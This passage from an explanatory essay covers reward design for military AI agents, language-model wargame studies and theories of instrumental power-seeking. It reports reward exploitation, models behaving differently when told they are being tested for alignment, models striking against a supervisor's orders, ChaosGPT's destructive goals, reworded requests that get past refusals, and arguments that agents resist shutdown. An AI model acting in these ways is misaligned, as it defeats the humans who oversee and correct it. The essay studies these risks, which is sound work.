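Corbett (2026), of the U.S. Army Cyber Institute, describes *AGAMOTTO*, a prototype planning tool that would let the leader of a small unit try out a plan in simulation or have a program search for a better one. He tested it on a mission the Army calls "attack to destroy", with two squads of about ten soldiers each in a mock village in the Californian desert. The friendly squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if it was destroyed itself. It earned 0.45 for each enemy death and lost 0.50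 for each friendly death. It also earned 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and lost 0.0008 for each that took it farther away.

Holding terrain can earn the most points in the wargame used in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025), a study from the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and the Naval Postgraduate School. A side gets 24 points in each phase that it holds the map's only city, and one point for each point of strength it takes from enemy units, which start with 100 each. Over a 40-phase game, holding the city throughout would earn 960 points, while destroying all the units of a six-unit enemy would earn 600. The score includes no separate bonus for victory.

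In this study, a manager trained by reinforcement learning sent groups of units to different areas, while fixed scripts controlled the units themselves. The manager's reward was its group's game score multiplied by the share of the group's original strength remaining. A manager that scored 100 points but lost half its force received a reward of 50. Against a fully scripted opponent, the learned manager with scripted units averaged 490 points a game, while a fully scripted player averaged about zero. A program that learned to control every unit directly lost badly, averaging −603.

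*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes a team reward for two-against-two air combat. The reward compares how directly each aircraft points at each opponent and averages the result over all pairs. The blue team scores highest when its aircraft point straight at the red ones and the red ones point straight away. A second term adds points for having more speed as well as a better angle. The reward has no term for winning. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama had also tried rewarding each aircraft for its own advantage, but the aircraft then worked against each other and left the formation uncovered. Brazilian fighter pilots recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres in recordings of fights that used the team reward.

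Two groups at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which share several members, combine most of these ideas for long-range missile combat. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) give 1,000 points for victory and −1,000 for defeat. At every step, an aircraft also gets up to 1 point for being close to an enemy and pointing at it, and loses up to 1 point when a missile is approaching. These three parts are weighted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so victory is worth 300 points and the best possible position is worth 0.4 points per step.

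*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for individual kills and penalties for individual deaths. The program won up to 87% of its fights during training. In one recorded fight, one aircraft drew the enemy's fire while the other attacked from the side. The reward had no term for acting as a decoy, although the researchers did train the network separately to pick out which enemy to attack first.

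### When a reward for strength leaves the goal unchanged

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (who later devised the coffee robot) proved that a designer can add rewards of a certain form without changing which policies are best. The designer first gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. In a war game, Φ might be high when the agent has more territory than its enemy. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives

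shaped reward = original reward + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points when its position improves and loses them when its position gets worse.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and both sides start level, with a potential of 0. On the first turn, the agent takes a lead that raises the potential to 0.5. It holds the lead for two turns and then wins, which ends the game and returns the potential to 0.

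| Turn | Event | Added reward | Value at the start of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the lead | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495 | 0.4950 |
| 2 | Holds it | 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005 | −0.0050 |
| 3 | Holds it | −0.005 | −0.0049 |
| 4 | Wins | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.4851 |
| | | **Total** | **0** |

The total is zero because each potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives in a state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Written out for any path, the added rewards are

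[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(*s*₁) in the second, and γ²Φ(*s*₂) likewise cancels. After *n* steps, only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If the potential is 0 when the game ends, this is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's score changes by the same amount, so the best policy without the extra rewards is still the best with them.

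If a designer forgets to set the final potential to 0 at the end of the game, the agent keeps a bonus for finishing with a large army, and it may give up some chance of winning to get it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any added reward that depends on states and actions but is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it makes the agent choose a policy that was not optimal before.

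Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, applied the theorem to Generals.io, an online strategy game. Two players expand across a grid, and each tries to capture the other's base, called the general. Territory and captured castles produce more soldiers. The original reward is 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and the potential is

Φ = 0.3 × land + 0.3 × army + 0.4 × castles.

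Each of the three parts is the logarithm of the agent's amount divided by the enemy's, scaled to stay between −1 and 1. Equal amounts give 0, and having half as much as the enemy subtracts as much as having twice as much adds. For example, if a ratio of 16 gave the maximum value of 1, an agent with twice the enemy's land, four times its army and the same number of castles would have a potential of 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0 = 0.225.

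The agent trained with shaping won 71.9% of 2,000 games against a version trained without it. The unshaped version quickly settled on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. The shaped version built up a material advantage first and took fewer unnecessary risks. After its training opponents were further improved, the agent reached the top 25 human players in the two-player game.

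Rewards that cancel out could still change play this much because the theorem is about optimal policies, and neither network had learned to play optimally. Without shaping, a network gets feedback on its play only after hundreds of moves. With shaping, it gets a signal as soon as it captures a castle, so it learns sooner which positions tend to lead to victory. Each new version trained against fixed copies of earlier ones, so a policy that was best against those opponents under the original reward was still best under the shaped one.

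In this design, land and soldiers are instrumental, because the agent gains no net reward from having them unless they help it win. We can't tell from the reward formula whether the trained network came to value them for their own sake.

### When a bonus makes it worth prolonging the war

A designer might think it simpler to give the agent a small bonus on every turn that it is ahead. Suppose the bonus is 0.02, a victory is worth 1, and the discount factor is again 0.99. An agent that stays ahead forever earns

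0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.

Winning immediately would earn the agent a reward of only 1 and stop the bonus. If the agent can keep its lead safely, its best strategy would therefore be to leave the enemy too weak to recover and never end the war.

Delaying a certain victory by one turn reduces its value to the agent by 1%, or 0.01, but earns a bonus of 0.02. The same comparison applies on every later turn. In general, a bonus *b* makes delay worthwhile when it exceeds (1 − γ) times the value of winning. The designer could fix this by cutting the bonus to less than 0.01 or replacing it with a potential-based bonus.

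Risk also limits the agent's incentive to delay winning. If the agent had some chance on each turn of losing its lead for good and earning no further rewards, delaying would stop being worthwhile once that chance rose above about 1%. A time limit would not by itself remove the incentive. If the agent could still win on the last turn, it would do best to wait until then and collect the bonus in the meantime.

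Li and colleagues' air combat program receives a bonus of this type, but the reward for victory is much larger. Whether the program should delay victory to collect more bonuses depends on the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. At 0.99, delaying victory by one step would lose the program 3 points and gain it at most 0.4, so it should win as soon as it can. At 0.999, with the same rewards, the delay would lose only 0.3 points, so a program that could safely hold a position that earned more than three-quarters of the maximum bonus would do better to wait.

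TABX avoids the problem differently, by rewarding changes in relative health. A team that is ahead earns nothing by staying ahead, and it loses the points it gained if it lets the enemy's healers undo the damage. The health rewards do not cancel completely, because the potential doesn't return to 0 at the end. Apart from the effect of discounting, they leave a bonus for winning with healthy survivors, a goal most commanders would accept.

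Corbett's reward for approaching the enemy is easier to exploit. A squad that takes one step forward and one step back gains 0.002 and loses 0.0008, so it earns a net 0.0012 for ending where it started. A reward based on a potential would prevent this, because the gain and loss would cancel when the squad returned to the same state (apart from discounting, which would leave it no better off if it had started from a positive potential). Moving closer at each of an episode's 5,000 decisions would earn 10 points, more than the 9.5 for destroying an enemy squad of ten, including the points for individual deaths.

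In Corbett's tests, the standard version of the program averaged 7.75 points per episode. It had no kills or losses, so its points must have come from moving closer. Another version, trained without the points for individual deaths, averaged one enemy kill and half a friendly loss per episode but scored only 2.04. Choosing between them by score alone would have favored the version that didn't fight.

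Corbett thinks training probably settled too early on a route that was good but not the best. The discount factor of 0.99 supports this explanation, because it makes all the future rewards for approaching worth at most 0.2 together, and a squad near the enemy would have gained far more from a successful attack. The small rewards were evidently easy for the program to learn from, and it never found the large ones. He concludes that this kind of training is probably not enough on its own and suggests starting from the human leader's plan.

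The Lockheed Martin agent shows a mild version of the same effect. The cautious shooter earned 3 points for every decision with the enemy in its gunsight, whether the enemy was 1,500 or 2,500 feet away, although its guns did three times as much damage at the shorter range. It got no bonus for winning, and a kill would end the fight and its chance to earn more points. Pope and colleagues report that this policy put keeping a scoring position ahead of doing more damage, as expected from this reward. It still won fights, because in this simulator an aircraft that keeps an enemy in its gunsight for long destroys it.

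### How far "values battlefield supremacy" describes these systems

All these programs are designed power-seeking in a limited sense, because their makers deliberately rewarded an advantage over an enemy. The description "values battlefield supremacy" fits some of them much better than others. It fits the Generals.io agent's reward worst, because there an advantage counts only as a step towards winning. It fits the wargame with the city better, because holding the city earns points whether or not it helps to defeat anybody, although only for 40 phases and on a map of 100 hexagons.

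The Brazilian reward, designed by Dantas and colleagues, is perhaps the clearest case of a means that has become the whole goal. A good angle is useful to a pilot because it leads to a good shot, but this reward measures only angle and speed. A policy that could hold the advantage without shooting anybody down would get no extra reward for a kill. In practice, the policies with the highest rewards also had some of the shortest fights, which the researchers take as a sign of decisive engagements. They plan to add a term to the reward for the probability of a kill.

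None of these rewards covers supremacy in the wider sense of controlling people or escaping control. The Lockheed Martin agent could only move the aircraft's control surfaces and change its thrust, so it could not refuel, recruit allies or interfere with an order to stop. Each fight lasted at most five minutes, and nothing the agent did in one fight gave it more strength in the next. An alarming description of its reward would be technically correct but misleading about what the program could do.

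A longer horizon would change this even if the reward stayed the same. The discount factor applies to each decision, so a program that decides less often has a longer horizon in real time. At 0.99, the Lockheed Martin flying policies had a horizon of 2 seconds. The Brazilian policy holds each choice of heading and speed for about five seconds, so the usual setting of 0.99 gives it a horizon of about eight minutes. A program that planned a whole campaign and made one decision a day would have a horizon of about 100 days at the same discount factor. Fuel stocks, repair crews and the enemy's factories would then affect its expected score, even if its reward still counted only territory.

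DARPA's move to combat beyond visual range is a small step in this direction. Simulated fights last up to 15 minutes in Li and colleagues' study, three times as long as an AlphaDogfight match, and up to 800 seconds in Liu and colleagues' study. Both programs also decide when to fire missiles. Each aircraft has only four, so firing one now can leave the aircraft weaker later.

Giving a program more to control would matter at least as much. The Brazilian researchers replaced only one part of an existing control system with a learned policy. Hand-written rules still handle collisions, incoming threats and the return to base, and they override the policy. This is sensible because the reward has no term for returning to base. If the learned policy also controlled the return, the reward would encourage it to stay in any fight where it had the better angle.

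Even the current setup contains a weak incentive of this kind. A training fight ends when a higher-priority rule takes over, and the policy then receives no further reward. The reward therefore favours avoiding a takeover when the policy is likely to stay ahead and triggering one when it is likely to fall behind. The researchers did not report either behaviour, and a policy that controls only heading and speed has few ways to influence when a takeover happens. It would have more if it also controlled its own fuel reports or radio link.

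## Telling a language model to win a war

A commander can give a language model a goal in an ordinary sentence, without a reward formula or a combat simulator. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The second stage often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. The commander's order doesn't change the network, so the same model can be told to make peace or to invade. How it interprets either order depends on this earlier training, in which the commander had no part.

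### ChaosGPT

In the plainest case, a user told a language model to seek power. The user ran Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model write its own next prompts, and gave it five goals. These included "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality", as Vice reported in *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* describes the dominance goal as an aim to "accumulate maximum power". The user also gave the model the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

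The agent could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents. It ran in a continuous mode, repeatedly giving itself new prompts. According to Know Your Meme, it looked up nuclear weapons and tried unsuccessfully to recruit other AI tools. The site dates the first video of the experiment to 5 April 2023. When Vice wrote about it, its only effect on the outside world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

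This was designed power-seeking, since the user explicitly made power part of the goal. The model's training did not stop it from taking on the task, and it failed because it lacked the ability. That is little reassurance now that agents with much more modest goals have broken into another company's systems.

### From a prompt to an invasion

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early experiment with numbers that others could compare, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight fictional nations, named after colours, dealt with one another for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, a single language model played all eight. Every day it received, for each nation, a prompt with four main parts:

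- **Role.** The model made its nation's military and foreign-policy decisions, and its actions would "have real-world consequences". The researchers didn't tell it that this was a simulation.
- **Objective.** Each nation had a short description of its aims and rivalries, with ratings for aggression and willingness to use force.
- **State of the conflict.** The prompt listed earlier actions and their consequences, the latest changes in resources, and which nations had nuclear weapons.
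- **Permitted actions.** There were 27, from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. A nation could take up to three a day and send any number of messages.

The model wrote up to 250 words of private reasoning, followed by a list of actions in a fixed format. Ordinary software read the list and adjusted the nations' resources by set amounts. A second language model then described the consequences, and its summary went into the next day's prompt. The model that played the nations produced only text, and the software around it turned the words "execute full on invasion" into a simulated invasion.

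Some nations had dominance among their aims and others did not:

| Nation | Aim in the prompt | Aggression (out of 10) | Willingness to use force (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Become a dominant global player again and expand "by all available means" | 10 | 10 |
| Red | Gain territory and international influence | 6 | 10 |
| Blue | Uphold its global leadership and spread democracy | 8 | 10 |
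| Purple | Promote peace, its values and its members' prosperity | 2 | 6 |

Rivera and colleagues scored each day's actions for escalation. A nation that built up its army (4 points), formed an alliance (4) and cut diplomatic relations with a rival (12) would score 20. In the scenario that began without any attack, GPT-3.5 averaged about 21 and GPT-4 about 10, while Claude 2 and Llama 2 stayed below 5. GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation. In one simulation, it played Red and justified a full nuclear attack on Purple as a way to remove a nuclear threat and "establish Red's dominance in the region", which was close to the goals in Red's description.

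Military strength rose under every model, although nations could disarm and improve their reputation by doing so. In a sample GPT-4 run, even peaceful Purple increased its military capacity on the day it opened peace talks with Orange. Purple's description didn't include strength as a goal, so arming itself was at most a means to its other aims.

To find out how much the written aims mattered, the researchers removed them but kept the nations' histories. Average escalation did not change significantly for any model they tested. GPT-3.5 did take significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, so the aims seem to have affected that model's rare, severe actions more than its everyday hostility. With only ten simulations per condition, the test could easily have missed smaller effects.

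Earlier training made a bigger difference. In the same scenario, the ordinary GPT-4 launched no nuclear strikes, while a version without instruction or safety training launched about 20 per simulation. One of that version's justifications ended, "We have it! Let's use it."

### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

All those models are obsolete. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three much newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, described only in words. The options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

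The models' aims varied with the scenario. Payne assumed that they would pursue their state's security, perhaps through power or territory, but did not make this explicit in the code. One side always had the role of aggressor. In a scenario about alliances, the briefing warned that the leader would lose its allies if it backed down, but didn't ask for dominance. The briefing for a first-strike scenario told both leaders that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

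In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the rung called "Limited Nuclear Use" or a higher one. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher rungs are only threats, so the figure may overstate how often a side used nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung and a random accident built into the simulation raised that choice to full nuclear war. No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the options were concessions.

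GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost to both other models every time and typically went no higher than moving nuclear weapons forward. It crossed the nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline and won six of the eight. The deadline, which was one line in the instructions, seems to matter, because GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold even in a race for mineral deposits, where defeat meant economic decline rather than destruction. But it may not explain the whole difference, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, and those with deadlines included the first-strike crisis.

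The model also added limits of its own. In one game, it wrote that its objective was to recover territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". When it chose nuclear strikes just before a deadline, it restricted them to military targets and ruled out population centres. Payne suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that enough pressure can overcome this reluctance, but he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. The profile of one of the two leaders listed "avoiding war" as a concern, so some of the restraint may have come from the prompt.

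Rewording a request can bypass such limits altogether. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), all nine models engaged with the decision of whether to launch a nuclear weapon when researchers presented the launch as a move in a board game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

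### Changing the instruction

Jensen and colleagues' own study is the largest of the newer tests, though it doesn't replicate Payne's. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems based on language models. They described situations to eight models, asked them to recommend a course of action to a named country, and collected about 380,000 answers. They didn't tell the models to seek dominance.

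In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of its answers. Recommendations to actually use them were rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro made them most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all. The researchers then added sentences to the same scenarios saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use more often. When a model got the same escalation prompt five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts.

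Repeated play could account for a good part of the gap between these much lower rates and Payne's 95%, because he counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in his study lasted about 16 turns, or 32 choices for the two sides together. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 46% of games (1 − 0.981³²) would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the models, the scenarios or the rules of the game.

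In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a cleaner test of deadlines. Two models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. He didn't tell them to dominate anybody, but he did tell them to rank attacking while the other side did nothing first, then peace, then mutual attack, and being the only victim last. Every game could last at most ten periods. War broke out in 65% of games when the models didn't know about this limit, and in all 80 games when they did.

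That is what game theory predicts for players who follow this ranking. In the tenth period there is no future cooperation to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other side does. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In games with no known end, letting the models exchange messages reduced the share of wars to 42.5%, even though the messages weren't binding. Adding a third player raised it to 81.3%.

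The framing of a request can have a similar effect. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. Priming them to think about coercion made all eight escalate more, while a framing based on norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so these results don't show that the models became more willing to go to war.

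### Bold rules, borrowed roles and missing humans

Some of the aggression may come from the rules. In Payne's game, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and the wider the gap, the more it gained. Threats against cities had limited effect until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. A leader that made concessions to an opponent who didn't would lose territory, which makes the absence of concessions less surprising. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see the territory change after every turn.

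Real orders can reward boldness too. A commander who tells a system to control the battlefield also gives it a goal that doesn't include avoiding civilian deaths, unless the order or the model's training adds that.

The models may also have been playing a role. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". In a game against a copy of itself, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its "role as aggressor" and a line in its instructions about an opportunity that might not come again. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, so the role can't fully explain the models' behavior.

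Whether the model was playing a role makes no difference to the people under attack, but it matters for predicting what the model will do next. A role should disappear when somebody rewrites the prompt, whereas a preference for power learned in training could carry over into unrelated tasks.

A related problem is that models act differently when they know they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war in 32 scenarios. Half the time, the model was told that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what people want. This lowered willingness in all 20 models, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Models that recognise a war game as a safety test may therefore look more peaceful than they would be in use.

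Payne's games had no human players, so it is hard to say whether people would have done better. Rivera and colleagues point out that people tend to be more cautious in similar war games, but those people weren't playing the same game. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues directly compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

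Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models teach us about models and very little about crises run by people. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because models learn from the published literature on nuclear strategy and from governments' public statements. The literature covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, a model could be biased towards coercion even when it is ordered only to defend a border.

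### Advice and authority in military planning

In 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense tested five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. The U.S. military's Thunderforge project now uses language models to support planning for a whole theatre of war, as Corbett notes. Senior commanders and their staffs lead that planning. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that other militaries also use AI for decision support. Payne told Axios that nobody was "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models were already advising human strategists and would do more of it.

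These are advisory uses, whereas in Payne's and Rivera's simulations the models' choices took effect without anyone's approval. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

A model that only gives advice can still gain something close to authority. Rivera and colleagues warned that officers with more information than they can absorb may come to rely on a model and carry out its proposals with little thought, effectively leaving the model in charge. The model also determines which options a commander sees. If it leaves out every plan that gives up ground, the commander may approve an escalation without knowing there was an alternative.

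It is also not enough to tell the model in its prompt that it lacks authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in simulations by Xu and colleagues in 2025, some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. A military that wants only advice from a model therefore has to build the limit into the surrounding software, so that the model's output cannot start an attack without a person's approval.

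## Why systems built for other goals may seek power

Peaceful Purple's arms build-up in Rivera and colleagues' war game fits an older argument about AI systems in general. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reasons to survive, gather resources and keep its options open. Researchers have since proved theorems that support parts of this argument, but philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from the theorems about the machines people will build.

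### The argument in words

Suppose an army gives a machine the single final goal of keeping a field hospital supplied. The machine can't deliver anything if an enemy destroys it or an operator switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid both. More trucks and fuel would help, and so would knowing which roads have mines. If a technician changed its goal to supplying a different hospital, the first one would go short, so the machine also has a reason to prevent that change. It would have nearly all the same reasons if its goal were to supply a radar station or a library.

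Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these instrumental goals are forms of power in the broad sense. A destroyed machine can't pursue any goal, and money, energy and information are useful for a great many goals.

Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He also held that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals, which he called the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, making a machine more intelligent won't by itself make it dislike power.

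### Counting goals in a small world

We can use the six-place world from the earlier explanation of POWER to put a number on "a wide range of goals". From its starting place, the robot moves either to A, a dead end, or to B, where it can stay or go on to one of three other dead ends, C, D or E. In this version, A is a depot where technicians switch the robot off for good.

For a very patient robot, only the final resting place matters, because it stays there so long that the rewards along the way are negligible. It will go to the depot only if A has the highest reward of the five resting places. With random rewards, each place is equally likely to be the best, so this happens in one case out of five. In the other four, the best resting place is B or lies beyond it. Under most goals, the robot therefore does better by avoiding the depot and keeping its options open, even though none of those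 goals refers to options or survival.

A less patient robot has a weaker tendency. Write *a* and *b* for the rewards at A and B, and *m* for the best reward among B, C, D and E. With a discount factor of γ, the robot prefers B when

(1 − γ)*b* + γ*m* > *a*.

Since *a* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below a given number in that range equals that number. The share of goals that favour B is therefore the average of the left-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + 4γ/5, or 0.5 + 0.3γ. When γ is 0.9, the share is 77%. A robot that considers only the next step is as likely to choose the depot as B.

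Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that doesn't require rewards to be evenly spread. For any reward function, they consider every permutation, meaning every way of assigning the same rewards to different places. Whenever A has the highest reward, swapping A's and B's rewards makes B the best place, so at least as many permutations favour the B side as favour A. The same holds in any world where one set of resting places contains a copy of another, as long as neither set overlaps with the remaining options. A "resting place" can also be a repeated pattern, such as a patrol between two hills.

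Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, like the depot. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient, optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, without proof, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see all of it, and the agent's policy is optimal. The result about where an agent ends up also requires the agent to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. That result doesn't cover the agent's route, so a robot may still pass through a place where it tends not to finish.

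Gaining POWER isn't always the best course either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it is the wrong choice for most goals. POWER is an average across goals, so a state that is very valuable for a few goals can have higher POWER than a state that is better for most of them.

### From perfect planners to trained systems

No real combat program is an optimal planner, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that a system doesn't have to be optimal to tend to seek power. The tendency depends on whether its decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that a change to one of its settings, such as the reward function engineers supply during training, can move its choice from one group of outcomes to another.

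Suppose a reward function sends the robot to the depot because A has the highest reward. Swapping A's reward with that of B, C, D or E gives four different reward functions, each of which sends the robot to the B side. No two depot-seeking reward functions produce the same result in this way, because repeating the swap recovers the original. At least four times as many permutations therefore favour the B side as favour the depot. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many would.

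Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has five opening moves. They compare moving down a ladder with the other four moves. A player that picks at random chooses one of those four 80% of the time. For a player that takes whichever move gives the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour the four as favour the ladder. The same ratio holds for a learner that tries moves, estimates their rewards and sticks with the best.

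A player that always goes down the ladder is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. Similarly, a drone with a fixed program to return to base at a certain hour will do so whatever mission it is given.

A system's retargetability also depends on its ability. DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari games from the screen, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward outside that room could influence it. A later method, Go-Explore, can explore far more of the game, so a reward for reaching a distant sword can change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that the tendency to seek power will therefore grow as AI improves. On this view, people can switch off a weak system because it can't learn how to stop them.

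How a reward function relates to a trained system's goals remains uncertain. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would probably train different internal goals into a capable agent, but they note that a network doesn't necessarily pursue the reward it was trained on. They also say that their results needn't cause concern if the AI's goals match human interests, or if retargeting changes its immediate actions but not the final outcomes. And they don't yet see how to apply the theorem to worlds with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, a description that roughly fits a battlefield.

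### Options that nobody can rank

These theorems mostly concern agents that add up rewards over time. Tarsney uses a more general model, in which an agent faces a series of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. He represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance and can produce any utility function except one that makes the agent indifferent to everything.

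In this model, an agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. If one option allows every lottery that another allows, and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the option with the larger range. If the larger range lets the agent do at least slightly better whatever its goal, the agent will choose it with probability 1. It will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger range.

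Survival fits this account well. A machine that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leaves the world much as it would have been without the machine. Survival therefore adds possibilities without removing any. Free information does the same, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If "power" means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are mathematically simple, but replies that they still matter because they imply that an agent may sacrifice something or run a risk to gain power. He also admits that one real set of options rarely includes everything in another, because almost every choice rules something out.

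When neither option contains the other, there may be no answer to which gives more power. Imagine that a campaign can end in five ways. One command post would let a machine rule out a single outcome, leaving the other four equally likely. Another would let it raise the probability of a single outcome to 3/7, with 1/7 for each of the others. The better post depends on the machine's goal:

| Goal | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can promote one outcome |
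|---|---|---|
| Avoid one outcome, with any other equally good | 1 | 6/7 |
| Achieve one outcome, with all others worthless | 1/4 | 3/7 |

Tarsney uses this kind of example to prove that no ranking of all options by power can always predict which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose. To make that prediction, we need to know more about how the agent got its goals. A researcher can use POWER to rank the two command posts only after choosing a set of goals. Empowerment is calculated without a list of goals, so we can't use it to predict which post the machine would want.

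### A real chance of dominance

The ranking problem matters less when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because an agent that can do slightly less loses only a little expected utility. But he thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a crowded world where nobody can come close to such power and every attempt to gain it is dangerous.

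An agent's reason to seek power also depends on its odds of success. If a successful attempt gives the agent its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt gives it its worst, worth 0, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is greater than the utility the agent expects without trying. A system that expects 0.9 from obeying orders therefore needs a chance above 90%, while one that expects only 0.1 because its owners are about to scrap it needs just over 10%.

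Military dominance can fall short of near-absolute power. Air supremacy doesn't let a force dictate an election or a treaty, and a defeated opponent may still have nuclear weapons. So a system that controlled every drone in a valley would have gained little that helps with most goals. The argument that systems built for other goals may seek power is much stronger if a system's advantage extends to everything that could stop it, including rival forces, its own power supply and the officers who could replace it. Dominance would then be useful even to a system whose only goal was to keep a hospital supplied.

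Several military systems of similar strength would limit one another, which makes each one's behaviour harder to predict from instrumental convergence alone. A military that tries to build a system stronger than any other is trying to create the situation in which predictions from instrumental convergence are most reliable.

### Competition without opposed goals

An agent can gain power without taking it from anybody. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the group will accept any topping one of them suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and refuse to give way, one person can have the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Opposing armies are in this kind of conflict almost by definition, but a machine and its own commander don't have to be.

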